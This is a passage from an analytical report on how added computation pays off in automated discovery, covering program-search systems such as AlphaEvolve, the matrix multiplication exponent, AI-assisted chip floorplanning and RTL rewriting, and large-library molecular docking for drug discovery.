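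One test was to speed up a kernel, a program that carries out a single operation on a graphics processor. The best human entry in a competition took 1,371 microseconds. With the same number of samples, four versions of the search produced these results:

| Builds on earlier programs | Trains the model | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
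| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training alone barely helped, while the archive alone made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Using both made it 4.4 times as fast. When the model's weights stayed fixed, the average and best scores stagnated, while continued training kept producing better programs. These results come from a single task, however. In another kernel competition the method failed to beat the best human entry, and on one mathematical problem it did worse than AlphaEvolve's earlier result.

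Two papers from October 2026 describe attempts to reduce the computation this learning requires. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the weight updates with an evolving memory. With the same small model of 8 billion parameters, the memory version scored higher on all five mathematical tasks tested and used about a sixth of the computation. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a method that trains only a compact model to suggest high-level changes, which avoids training the much larger model that writes the programs.

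The archive helps more on some problems than on others. On a problem about overlapping sets of numbers that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, the best of 25,600 independent samples from TTT-Discover's model beat AlphaEvolve's record. On the kernel task, independent samples were nearly four times slower than the best human entry. A likely reason is that a single program can run a good optimiser on the Erdős problem, while a fast kernel needs many successive edits.

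Gideoni and colleagues found that two simple baselines matched or beat elaborate evolution systems in all four areas they tested, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions. They concluded that the setup around the search matters more than the search procedure. Open systems have also caught up with AlphaEvolve on many tasks. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results equal to or better than AlphaEvolve's published ones on five of nine benchmarks.

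### Refining an old answer or starting again

Progress on one problem slowed and then picked up again. The problem is to choose a probability distribution between −1/4 and 1/4 so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a density with the lowest possible peak. The sum's peak density for any distribution a program finds is an upper bound on that minimum, so the scorer only has to calculate this peak.

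| Search | Upper bound | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 1.50973 | – |
| AlphaEvolve, first version | 1.50530 | 0.00443 |
| AlphaEvolve, about six months later | 1.50317 | 0.00213 |
| ThetaEvolve, starting from AlphaEvolve's answer | 1.50314 | 0.00003 |
| TTT-Discover, starting from scratch | 1.50287 | 0.00027 |

ThetaEvolve, another system that trains its model during the search, gained almost nothing by refining an existing distribution, while TTT-Discover gained nine times as much by finding a different one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because TTT-Discover's model had 120 billion parameters and ThetaEvolve's had 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover reached only 1.50525, so much of the new record is due to the larger model. Mathematicians have proved only that the minimum is at least 1.28, so nobody knows how much lower the value can go.

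### How a 23% speed-up becomes 1%

AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own software. Training Gemini, Google's main language model, relies on a kernel that splits large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

The difference between the two figures follows from the kernel's share of the work. If the kernel takes up a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

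p · (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the kernel's running time falls by 18.7%. For this to save 1% of the total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5.3%. Each further 23% speed-up would save less, because the kernel's share of the training time shrinks. A second would save 0.8% of the original training time and a third 0.7%.

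The saving is still useful because Google trains very large models, but it does little to improve the next proposer. If loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.05 quoted for language models, using the saved 1% of compute for more training lowers the loss by about 0.05%. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that automated search replaced several months of work with days, while Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) gives the length of the replaced work as weeks.

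The value of other percentage gains at Google also depends on what they apply to. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in all of Google's data centres, which is a very large total. A 32% speed-up of another kernel, which computes attention, applies to one configuration of one model.

An improvement can also add little or nothing if another tool would have made it anyway. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. The software that later turns the design code into a physical circuit independently made the same saving. AlphaEvolve's edit made the saving earlier in the design process, but the finished chip would probably have been much the same without it.

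### Matrix multiplication: a restart and a floor

The ordinary way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

A method for multiplying small matrices can be extended to large ones by treating each entry as a block of numbers and applying the method again to multiply the blocks. If the 4-by-4 method uses R multiplications, the work for n-by-n matrices grows as n^(log₄ R). Reducing R from 49 to 48 lowers this exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. By 2024, theorists using other methods had already lowered the upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AlphaEvolve's 48 was therefore a record for 4-by-4 matrices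 but not for large ones.

In late September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is below 2.258 for complex numbers, and on 2 October it released another that lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. Several researchers have since proved the October result in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete method. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. It assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress certain networks of calculations repeatedly, until they are smaller than a separate theorem allows. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2.

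Between 1969 and 2024, mathematicians covered about 84% of the distance from the obvious exponent of 3 to the true one. Progress was very slow in the last decade of that period. Maier suggests that the methods stalled near 2.37 because the true value is not 2. That can be only part of the explanation, since 2.37 was still 0.12 above the true value. The October proof closed that gap with a different argument, based on how polynomial multiplication behaves in a theory Strassen developed.

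A flat curve may thus mean that a method has reached its limit even though the problem still allows improvement. The case is much weaker evidence of how often a new proposer will restart progress, or what resources that will take. OpenAI changed the model, the kind of candidate (proofs instead of programs) and the quantity to improve, so its result and AlphaEvolve's are not points on one curve of progress against compute.

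The November proof ends the search for a lower exponent, regardless of the budget or of who or what proposes the methods. Methods for multiplying small matrices could still improve. A 4-by-4 method that works on blocks needs at least 23 multiplications (4^(9/4), rounded up), because fewer would give an exponent below 9/4. This limit is too far below 48 to settle whether a method with 47 multiplications exists for complex numbers.

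## Chip design

AlphaEvolve could usually score a candidate solution to a mathematical problem exactly within minutes. By contrast, the only exact test of a chip is to build it, which takes months, so chip designers rely on software estimates. The quick estimates are less accurate than the slow ones, and the return to automated chip design depends heavily on which estimate the search uses.

### From code to silicon

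Engineers first describe a circuit in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which states what each part computes and on which clock tick it stores a result. A synthesis program translates this code into a list of standard cells (small ready-made circuits such as logic gates) and the connections between them. Floorplanning fixes the positions of the macros, which are large blocks such as memories. Other software then places the standard cells, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out.

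PPA stands for power, performance and area. Performance usually means the highest clock frequency at which the circuit still works. Designers estimate it from the slack, the time available in a clock period minus the time the slowest signal needs. If the period is T and the worst slack is s, the highest frequency is

f = 1/(T − s)

A processor designed for a clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds with a worst slack of −0.23 nanoseconds can run at about 654 MHz instead of the intended 769 MHz. Faster circuits tend to need more power and area, and no standard formula combines performance, power and area (PPA). If PPA means performance divided by the product of power and area, a 14% improvement could come from a 12% smaller area alone, or from gains of 4% to 5% in all three.

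A floorplanning search rates rough layouts with a proxy, a formula that is quick to compute, because it cannot measure power, timing and area directly before the wires exist. A full design tool completes the placement and routing and then calculates these values, which can take hours for a large block. Measuring the finished chip gives the true values, but usually for only one version of the design.

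### AlphaChip

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network at Google to do floorplanning by trial and error. *Nature* published the method in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip. The network places the macros one at a time on a grid. A simpler algorithm then positions clusters of standard cells, and only at that point does the network receive its reward,

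R = −(W + 0.5D + 0.5C)

where W measures the length of the wires, D how densely the parts are packed and C how many wires compete for the same space. Users can change the weights. Google engineers recommended the density weight of 0.5 to outside testers.

The network can also learn from earlier chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a paper by AlphaChip's designers, reports that they pre-trained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours. On Ariane, a small open processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in 6. At that rate, pre-training saves about 42 hours per block, so if both stages use similar hardware, the time saved exceeds the time spent on pre-training by the second block. Placement quality also rose with the number of blocks in the training set.

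Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e AI chip, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. It reported that wiring in these layouts was on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in its human designers' layouts. These figures suggest rising returns, but they do not measure the return to computing power, because the chips, the software and the training examples also changed between generations. Wiring length is also only one influence on a chip's power use, performance and area.

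Google's comparison with commercial software used a better scoring method. In a blind study of 20 TPU blocks in 2020, engineers ranked layouts by their final metrics. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Licence terms prevented Google from publishing the underlying comparison.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argued that AlphaChip was slower than existing methods and produced worse layouts than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes to a layout, accepting some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck and fewer as the search proceeds. Markov drew on an unpublished manuscript from inside Google and on *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a 2023 study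 from the University of California, San Diego, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method. They said the group had skipped pre-training, collected training experience with 26 processes instead of 512, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped some runs before the network finished learning. The group's test circuits also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, whereas Google's blocks used technology below 7 nanometres, where wires crowd together differently.

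Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. He had also co-written the unpublished manuscript, which an internal Google committee had rejected because the data did not support its conclusions. *Nature* investigated the complaints and published an addendum in 2024 that upheld the paper. But Google did not give benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance to *Communications of the ACM*, which had asked for them and also published a revised version of Markov's critique.

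The San Diego group then repeated its work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time it used the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024, 256 collecting processes and twice the recommended length of training, and it added 7-nanometre test circuits. It also improved simulated annealing. These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor in 45-nanometre technology, after a commercial tool had completed each layout:

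| Method | CPU-hours | Proxy cost | Wiring (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 19,068 | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 21,507 | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 896 | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| RePlAce (academic software) | 0.31 | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
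| Cadence's commercial tool | 2.64 | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| Human experts | – | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

Lower is better in every column. The CPU-hours count one GPU as ten CPUs. The experts took less than 12 hours. Their layouts had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, and the reverse was true of simulated annealing. Wire length made up only 7% of the pre-trained network's cost, so the search was mostly reducing density and congestion. On the large 7-nanometre circuits, the commercial tool could route the experts' layouts with about as few errors as AlphaChip's, even though the experts' layouts had far higher proxy congestion.

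AlphaChip did particularly badly on BlackParrot. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of circuit and technology, but AlphaChip had better total timing in more than half. Human experts did better than AlphaChip overall on five of the six large designs.

The results partly support Google's argument about pre-training. Pre-training cut BlackParrot's wiring by 31%, and on a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, the network learned nothing useful without it. But on the ordinary Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that a network without pre-training reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one, whereas Google had reported an eightfold difference. Their own pre-training on a larger circuit failed when they included more than four variants of that circuit. Google's network, trained on 20 different blocks, outperformed theirs, which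 fits Google's claim that varied experience helps.

### What the dispute shows about returns to compute

Both sides cite the same follow-up study by Google researchers, which found that more GPUs made training faster and improved the final layout. Only the largest setup, with eight GPUs, reached the best score. Goldie and colleagues take this as evidence that the San Diego group's smaller budget hurt AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues point out that they also used eight GPUs and that, according to the same study, extra data-collection processes speed up training without improving the result.

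Longer training brought diminishing returns. On the enlarged Ariane, one pre-trained network improved sharply after about 50 hours, then by only 4% over the next 125. Changing the search method helped more. The group's earlier version of simulated annealing ran 320 independent searches. The new version ran 80 and periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% in the same running time, with a quarter of the processors.

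At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the pre-trained AlphaChip run on BlackParrot cost about $2,100 and simulated annealing about $36. Both sums are trivial for a company making thousands of chips, so the extra cost would be worth paying if AlphaChip reliably produced even slightly better layouts.

More compute helps little if a lower proxy cost does not produce a better chip. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts with fairly low proxy costs, Cheng and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation between proxy cost and wire length (0.40), a weaker one with power (0.32) and almost none with timing (0.05 to 0.09). Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it excluded poor layouts, which makes any correlation look weaker. But late in a search, all the candidates are good, so additional compute has to improve chips within this range.

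The same study also contains evidence of a closer link between proxy cost and timing. Across nine separate AlphaChip training runs on Ariane, the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better total timing in 31 of 36 pairs. Across ten runs of simulated annealing, this was true of only 29 of 45 pairs. Total timing shortfalls in the AlphaChip runs ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, so a designer could gain a lot by repeating the search and using the full design tool to choose the best layout.

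Researchers have since tried to improve the reward or give the network an easier task. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the network adjust an existing layout, because rewards are inaccurate when it places everything from scratch. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from expert layouts.

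The public tests are evidence against AlphaChip being the best general floorplanner. It may still have beaten Google's engineers on TPU blocks, which the tests could not include because Google has not released them.

### Commercial tools and Nvidia's adders

Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus search over the settings of the design software, much as a hyperparameter tuner searches over training settings. Each trial runs the real tools, so its score is more accurate than AlphaChip's proxy but takes far longer to compute.

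The published results come from the vendors and their customers. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had taped out 100 chips with DSO.ai, with up to 25% lower power and more than three times the productivity. Cadence advertised up to 20% better power, performance and area and ten times the productivity when it launched Cerebrus in 2021. Neither company published the number of runs with these figures. The figures are also the best results from many projects, so they would tend to rise with the number of customers even if the tools never improved. One customer, the memory maker SK hynix, reported 15% less standard-cell area but a chip only 5% smaller, because standard cells fill only part of a chip.

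Nvidia has disclosed more about the computation behind its system, PrefixRL, which designs adders and similar arithmetic circuits. A neural network adds or removes parts of a circuit, and a synthesis tool measures the area and delay after each change. Nvidia reports that PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than a commercial tool's at the same delay. Training took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs supporting each GPU. This is a single result, so it does not show how much of the saving in area came from the first thousand hours. Nvidia could spread the computation over many circuits, however, because its Hopper GPU contains nearly 13,000 designed this way.

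### OpenAI's models as circuit designers

In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI described language models that rewrite the RTL code itself. A synthesis tool can simplify the logic within a given structure, but the code largely fixes where the circuit stores intermediate results and which operations share hardware. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), gives the example of a circuit that adds 16 products. A chain of adders performs the 15 additions one after another, while a balanced tree performs them in four layers, which shortens the delay and changes how many bits the circuit must store between steps.

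OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models, in early 2025. One rewritten multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by a similar amount with no change in speed. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector units and 10% in its matrix units, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

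The work with the chipmaker AMD was a harder test, because AMD's engineers had already spent years optimising the circuits. The models improved PPA by up to 14% on important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. Gains on blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU were below 10%. AMD has included some of the GPU changes in a recent tape-out and plans to use others in later versions.

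Synopsys tools checked that each rewritten circuit still behaved correctly and estimated its power, performance and area (PPA). Checking can be difficult when a rewrite changes the timing. A multiplier that finishes a cycle early can break a circuit designed to read the result a cycle later, and removing a storage register can lose data when the next part of the chip pauses. The checking software sometimes cannot determine whether a complex circuit is correct, so verification, as well as the system proposing the rewrites, limits how many ideas a search can use.

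Gains of this size on mature circuits suggest that the models found options that AMD's usual process had missed or not yet reached. But "up to 14%" is the best result among several blocks of the GPU, not a gain for the whole chip, and OpenAI has not published the average or the separate changes in power, frequency and area. The comparison with a year of ordinary work implies progress at least 2.4 times as fast in calendar time, but it does not account for the number of engineers or the computing power each approach required.

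### Newer models or more spending

OpenAI also tested five models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the model had to increase the throughput of the existing design. In the other, it had to design a new processor from a written specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, the score depended on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on hidden programs and on its estimated clock frequency.

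GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors when improving existing designs with a budget of about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model processes) per run. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Both had the same token budget, so this gain came from the newer model rather than longer runs, although the price per token may differ between them.

All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from scratch, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. Part of this advantage may come from an easier task, since a new design could leave out performance counters or some additional instructions that the original included. The generous area limit also lets a model gain speed by using far more silicon, which would make a poor product. The test therefore mainly measures the performance part of PPA.

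The 9,881 scored runs covered several token budgets, but the comparison at a single budget cannot show how quickly returns diminish as the budget grows. The commercial projects provide even less evidence on this. 雷峰网 notes that OpenAI has not said how many versions its models tried in each round for AMD. The models, the engineers' experience and the circuits all changed between the start of the Jalapeño work and the AMD results, so the larger gains cannot be credited to newer models alone.

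Savings at synthesis can also shrink during layout. If a model merges two adders into one, the circuit has fewer gates, but signals from distant parts of the chip must travel to the shared adder. The longer wires and extra switches can cancel the saving or require a slower clock.

The rewritten circuits work in the finished Jalapeño chip, but measuring how much they improved it would require an otherwise identical chip with the old circuits. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* reports that Jalapeño achieved 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak performance per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems in OpenAI's own tests. That figure also reflects the chip's overall architecture, and OpenAI based it on each chip's published power rating. For AMD's GPU, the public evidence stops at tape-out. Measurements of the finished chip would show whether it reaches the predicted frequency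 and power, but isolating the models' contribution would still require comparing the old and new blocks under the same conditions.

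## Screening molecules by computer

Drug researchers, like chip designers, use a fast estimate to choose which candidates to put through a slower, more accurate test. Most drugs are small molecules that act by binding to a protein, and docking programs predict which molecules will fit. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of molecules that researchers could readily obtain grew from 3.5 million to over 29 billion. Shoichet's group in San Francisco has screened libraries of very different sizes against the same protein, which gives an unusually direct test of how much additional computation improves the results.

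### How docking works

A virtual library is a list of molecules, most of which nobody has made. Suppliers such as Enamine list the molecules that stock ingredients could form through well-tested reactions, and they can make most of them to order. A docking program places each molecule in a pocket of the target protein in many positions and shapes, estimates the energy of each fit and keeps the best score. Researchers then rank the library by score, remove near-duplicates and implausible structures, and order some of the remaining molecules. They test in the laboratory whether these bind to the protein.

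Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, published two large screens in 2019. In one, it docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein found in the brain. This took 43,563 core-hours, or about one second per molecule on one processor core. The group then tested 549 molecules from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The hit rate was 22% to 26% among the best-scoring groups, 12% further down and zero near the bottom. The most potent molecule activated the receptor at 180 picomolar, an exceptionally low concentration.

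These results implied that the library contained about 453,000 molecules that bind to D4, far more than any laboratory could test. They also showed that the hit rate levels off among the best scores. Once a library contains enough molecules in that range, enlarging it adds more candidates but does not necessarily raise the hit rate.

Docking scores keep improving as libraries grow. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against three receptors and drew random subsets of different sizes. Above one million molecules, each tenfold increase improved the scores of the top 5,000 by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The gain per molecule still falls steeply, because each tenfold increase takes ten times as many dockings as the last.

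Small collections contain many natural products, drugs and similar molecules. Larger libraries contain proportionally fewer, but this seems to have done little harm to hit rates. One explanation for the success of small collections was that proteins have evolved to recognise such molecules, so larger libraries could have diluted the good candidates. The share of molecules nearly identical to such compounds was 19,000 times smaller in the study's library of three billion molecules than in the in-stock collection. However, the molecules that proved active in five large screens did not resemble these compounds.

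### One enzyme, three libraries

The best evidence on the effect of library size comes from AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics related to penicillin. Shoichet's group has screened three libraries against it. The potencies below are inhibition constants in micromolar (µM), where lower numbers mean stronger inhibitors. A molecule counts as a hit if its constant is below about 400 µM, which is weak for a finished drug.

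| Library | Molecules in the hit-rate calculation | Hits | Hit rate | Strongest inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11.4% | 1.3 µM |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22.4% | 0.46 µM |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44.0% | 0.22 µM |

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares the first two screens. A blog post by medchemash, *Virtual screening. Validated*, gives the counts. The third screen comes from *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026).

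Across the table, each tenfold increase in library size multiplied the hit rate by about 1.9 and made the best inhibitor about 2.3 times as potent. These are rough figures. With only 44 molecules tested, the first hit rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 24%, which includes the second hit rate. The 2025 study found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred molecules had been tested. The group's growing experience with AmpC may also have improved its later choices.

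The three screens also tested molecules from different parts of their rankings. The 1,296 molecules came from the top 1% of the 1.7 billion, while the 241 came from the top 0.0004% of the largest library. When medchemash counts only the top 44 molecules from the 1.7 billion, the hit rate is 47.7%, slightly higher than in the largest library. Stricter selection may therefore explain most of the largest library's apparent gain at this lenient threshold.

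Mailhot and colleagues made a fairer comparison by taking 187 high-ranking molecules from each of the two larger libraries. The library of 1.7 billion molecules yielded 11 inhibitors stronger than 13 µM, and the library of 13.2 billion yielded 27. The strongest inhibitors had inhibition constants of 0.86 and 0.22 µM, respectively. The library that was about eight times as large therefore gave about 2.5 times as many strong inhibitors for the same number of tests. Because the counts are small, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to nearly 5.

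Laboratory testing contributed more to the total output than computing did. The number of inhibitors rose 58-fold between the first two screens because the group tested 29 times as many molecules and the hit rate doubled.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one laboratory and concerns one unusually well-studied enzyme. The laboratory's leaders have co-founded companies that use docking. *The impact of compound library size on the performance of scoring functions* tests whether the benefit extends to other proteins and docking programs, and also reports more potent molecules in larger libraries. Mailhot and colleagues expect docking to do worse on the open, shallow surfaces where two proteins meet.

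### Errors at the top of the ranking

The molecule with the best score is partly a good binder and partly one whose score is wrong in its favour. Suppose that a molecule's true quality and the error in its score are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The score is the sum of the two. On average, true quality then makes up

1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

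of the winning score, and error makes up the other four-fifths.

Now suppose that the program also has a rare fault, which adds 15 points to the score of one molecule in 100,000. The average results are:

| Molecules docked | Best score, no fault | Winner's true quality | Best score, with fault | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 10.9 | 2.2 | 18.4 | 0.7 |
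| 1 billion | 13.6 | 2.7 | 23.6 | 1.7 |

Without the fault, a larger library still produces a better molecule, although the score exaggerates the improvement fivefold. With the fault, expanding the library from a thousand molecules to a million halves the true quality of the top-scoring molecule, while the top score more than doubles. The top-scoring molecule from a library of a billion is only slightly better than the one from a library of a thousand.

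Real screens have the same problem. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, Lyu and colleagues found that over 98% of the 100 top-ranked molecules had a wrong tautomer, meaning that the model had put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. For D4, the main artefacts were molecules bent into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. Such artefacts are hard to fix in advance because they differ between proteins and are too rare to show up in small trial runs. They almost disappear among molecules ranked below the top 100,000.

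The damage from artefacts depends on how many there are compared with the number of molecules a laboratory can test. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that ranks at the top, a library of a million contains 10 and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 would waste 10% of its tests with the smaller library and all of them with the larger one.

Lyu and colleagues propose testing molecules from across the ranking. In their simulation, they picked 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. In large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The lower-ranked picks need not be much worse, because the top million of a billion molecules may have very similar scores. Rescoring the best candidates with a second program can also help if the two programs make different errors.

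### Docking only part of the library

At the speed of the 2019 D4 screen, docking 13.2 billion molecules would take about 4.2 million core-hours, or 116 days on the 1,500 cores used then. Docking a trillion would take 24 years on the same cores. Researchers therefore look for ways to find the top-scoring molecules without docking the rest.

The simplest way to reduce docking time is to group similar molecules and dock one from each group. Shoichet's lab tried this in 2019 and cut docking time 22-fold, but lost almost all the discoveries. Only two of the original structural types remained from the 47 confirmed active molecules among the top 3,000, because the chosen representatives often fitted the protein much worse than the other molecules in their groups.

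Machine learning makes the choice of which molecules to dock less arbitrary. Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens*, docked one million molecules and used the scores to train a classifier to recognise likely top scorers. The classifier then screens a library of billions using a simple description of each molecule, and the docking program scores only the promising ones. Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2020) instead alternated between docking and retraining, much like Bayesian optimisation of hyperparameters. Their method found 87.9% of the 50,000 top-scoring molecules in a library of about 100 million after docking 2.4% of it, which reduced the number of molecules docked roughly 40-fold. The size of the reduction also depends on the docking program. In *Docking-score landscapes shape active-learning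 performance across Vina, Glide, and SILCS*, the same learning method recovered more of the top molecules with Vina's scores than with Glide's.

ChemSTEP, the method that Mailhot and colleagues used on the 13.2 billion molecules, needs no trained model. It docks a random sample, picks up to 100 varied molecules with good scores, docks the untested molecules most similar to them, and repeats. It found 50% of the top-scoring molecules after docking 0.03% of the library, 80% after 0.15% and about 92% after 0.5%. Docking the first 0.03% therefore found more of them than docking the next 0.47%. Once a search has found 90% of the top scorers, the rest are ten times as rare, so each one is about ten times as hard to find.

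Mailhot and colleagues put the saving at 500- to 1,500-fold, but this appears to leave out the initial random sample, which was 1% of the library. Counting the smaller sample they recommend, about 25 million molecules, the saving would be 200- to 250-fold. The required sample does not grow with the library, so including it would make little difference for a library of a trillion molecules. They estimate that screening a trillion would take less than a month on 5,000 processors.

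Chemical knowledge also reduced the computation 37-fold. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so the group needed to dock only the 360 million of these in the library.

These shortcuts make larger libraries practical to screen, but they do not correct errors in the docking score. They recover most of the list that full docking would have produced, including many of its artefacts.

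### Fewer drugs per research dollar

Cheaper screening has not so far made drugs cheaper to develop. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, which is about a hundredfold fall over sixty years (Scientific American, *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They called the trend Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law (the steady improvement of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards. During the same period, DNA sequencing, automated laboratory screening and computational chemistry became widespread or far cheaper.

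Screening may still have helped, since the decline might have been steeper without it. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, attributes much of the decline to past success. Old drugs stay effective and become cheap when their patents expire, so companies turn to diseases that earlier research failed to treat. These diseases often lack good laboratory or animal models, and a molecule that works in a poor model usually fails in patients. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, but many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer eligible patients.

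Scannell argues that a model's ability to predict results in patients generally matters more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many candidates. The example with normal errors supports him. Reducing the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.5 would double the true quality of the top-scoring molecule out of 1,000, from 1.4 to 2.9. With the original error, reaching 2.9 would require screening more than ten billion molecules.

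### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Phase 1 clinical trials mainly check safety in a small group, Phase 2 trials look for a benefit in patients, and Phase 3 trials test that benefit in a larger group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1. According to ProMarket, the usual Phase 1 success rate is about half. ProMarket also reports that AI-discovered molecules did no better than others in Phase 2, where about 40% succeeded.

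This pattern fits Scannell's argument. Software can help choose molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, but Phase 2 also tests whether blocking the chosen protein treats the disease. But the evidence is limited, because the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules. Even if all of them had completed Phase 2, a 40% success rate would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points.

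Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has advanced further than most drugs developed with AI. Insilico's AI system identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and helped to design the molecule, so the drug's results are evidence about more than library screening. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest reported dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Respiratory Therapy. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it describes as the first for a drug from generative AI. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, which should give much stronger evidence of whether the drug slows the disease.

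### How much time and money faster screening can save

Insilico takes 9 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for development. After that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", its chief executive says in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). The company identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years later. Eliminating the first 9 to 18 months would therefore shorten a project of this length by only 7% to 14%.

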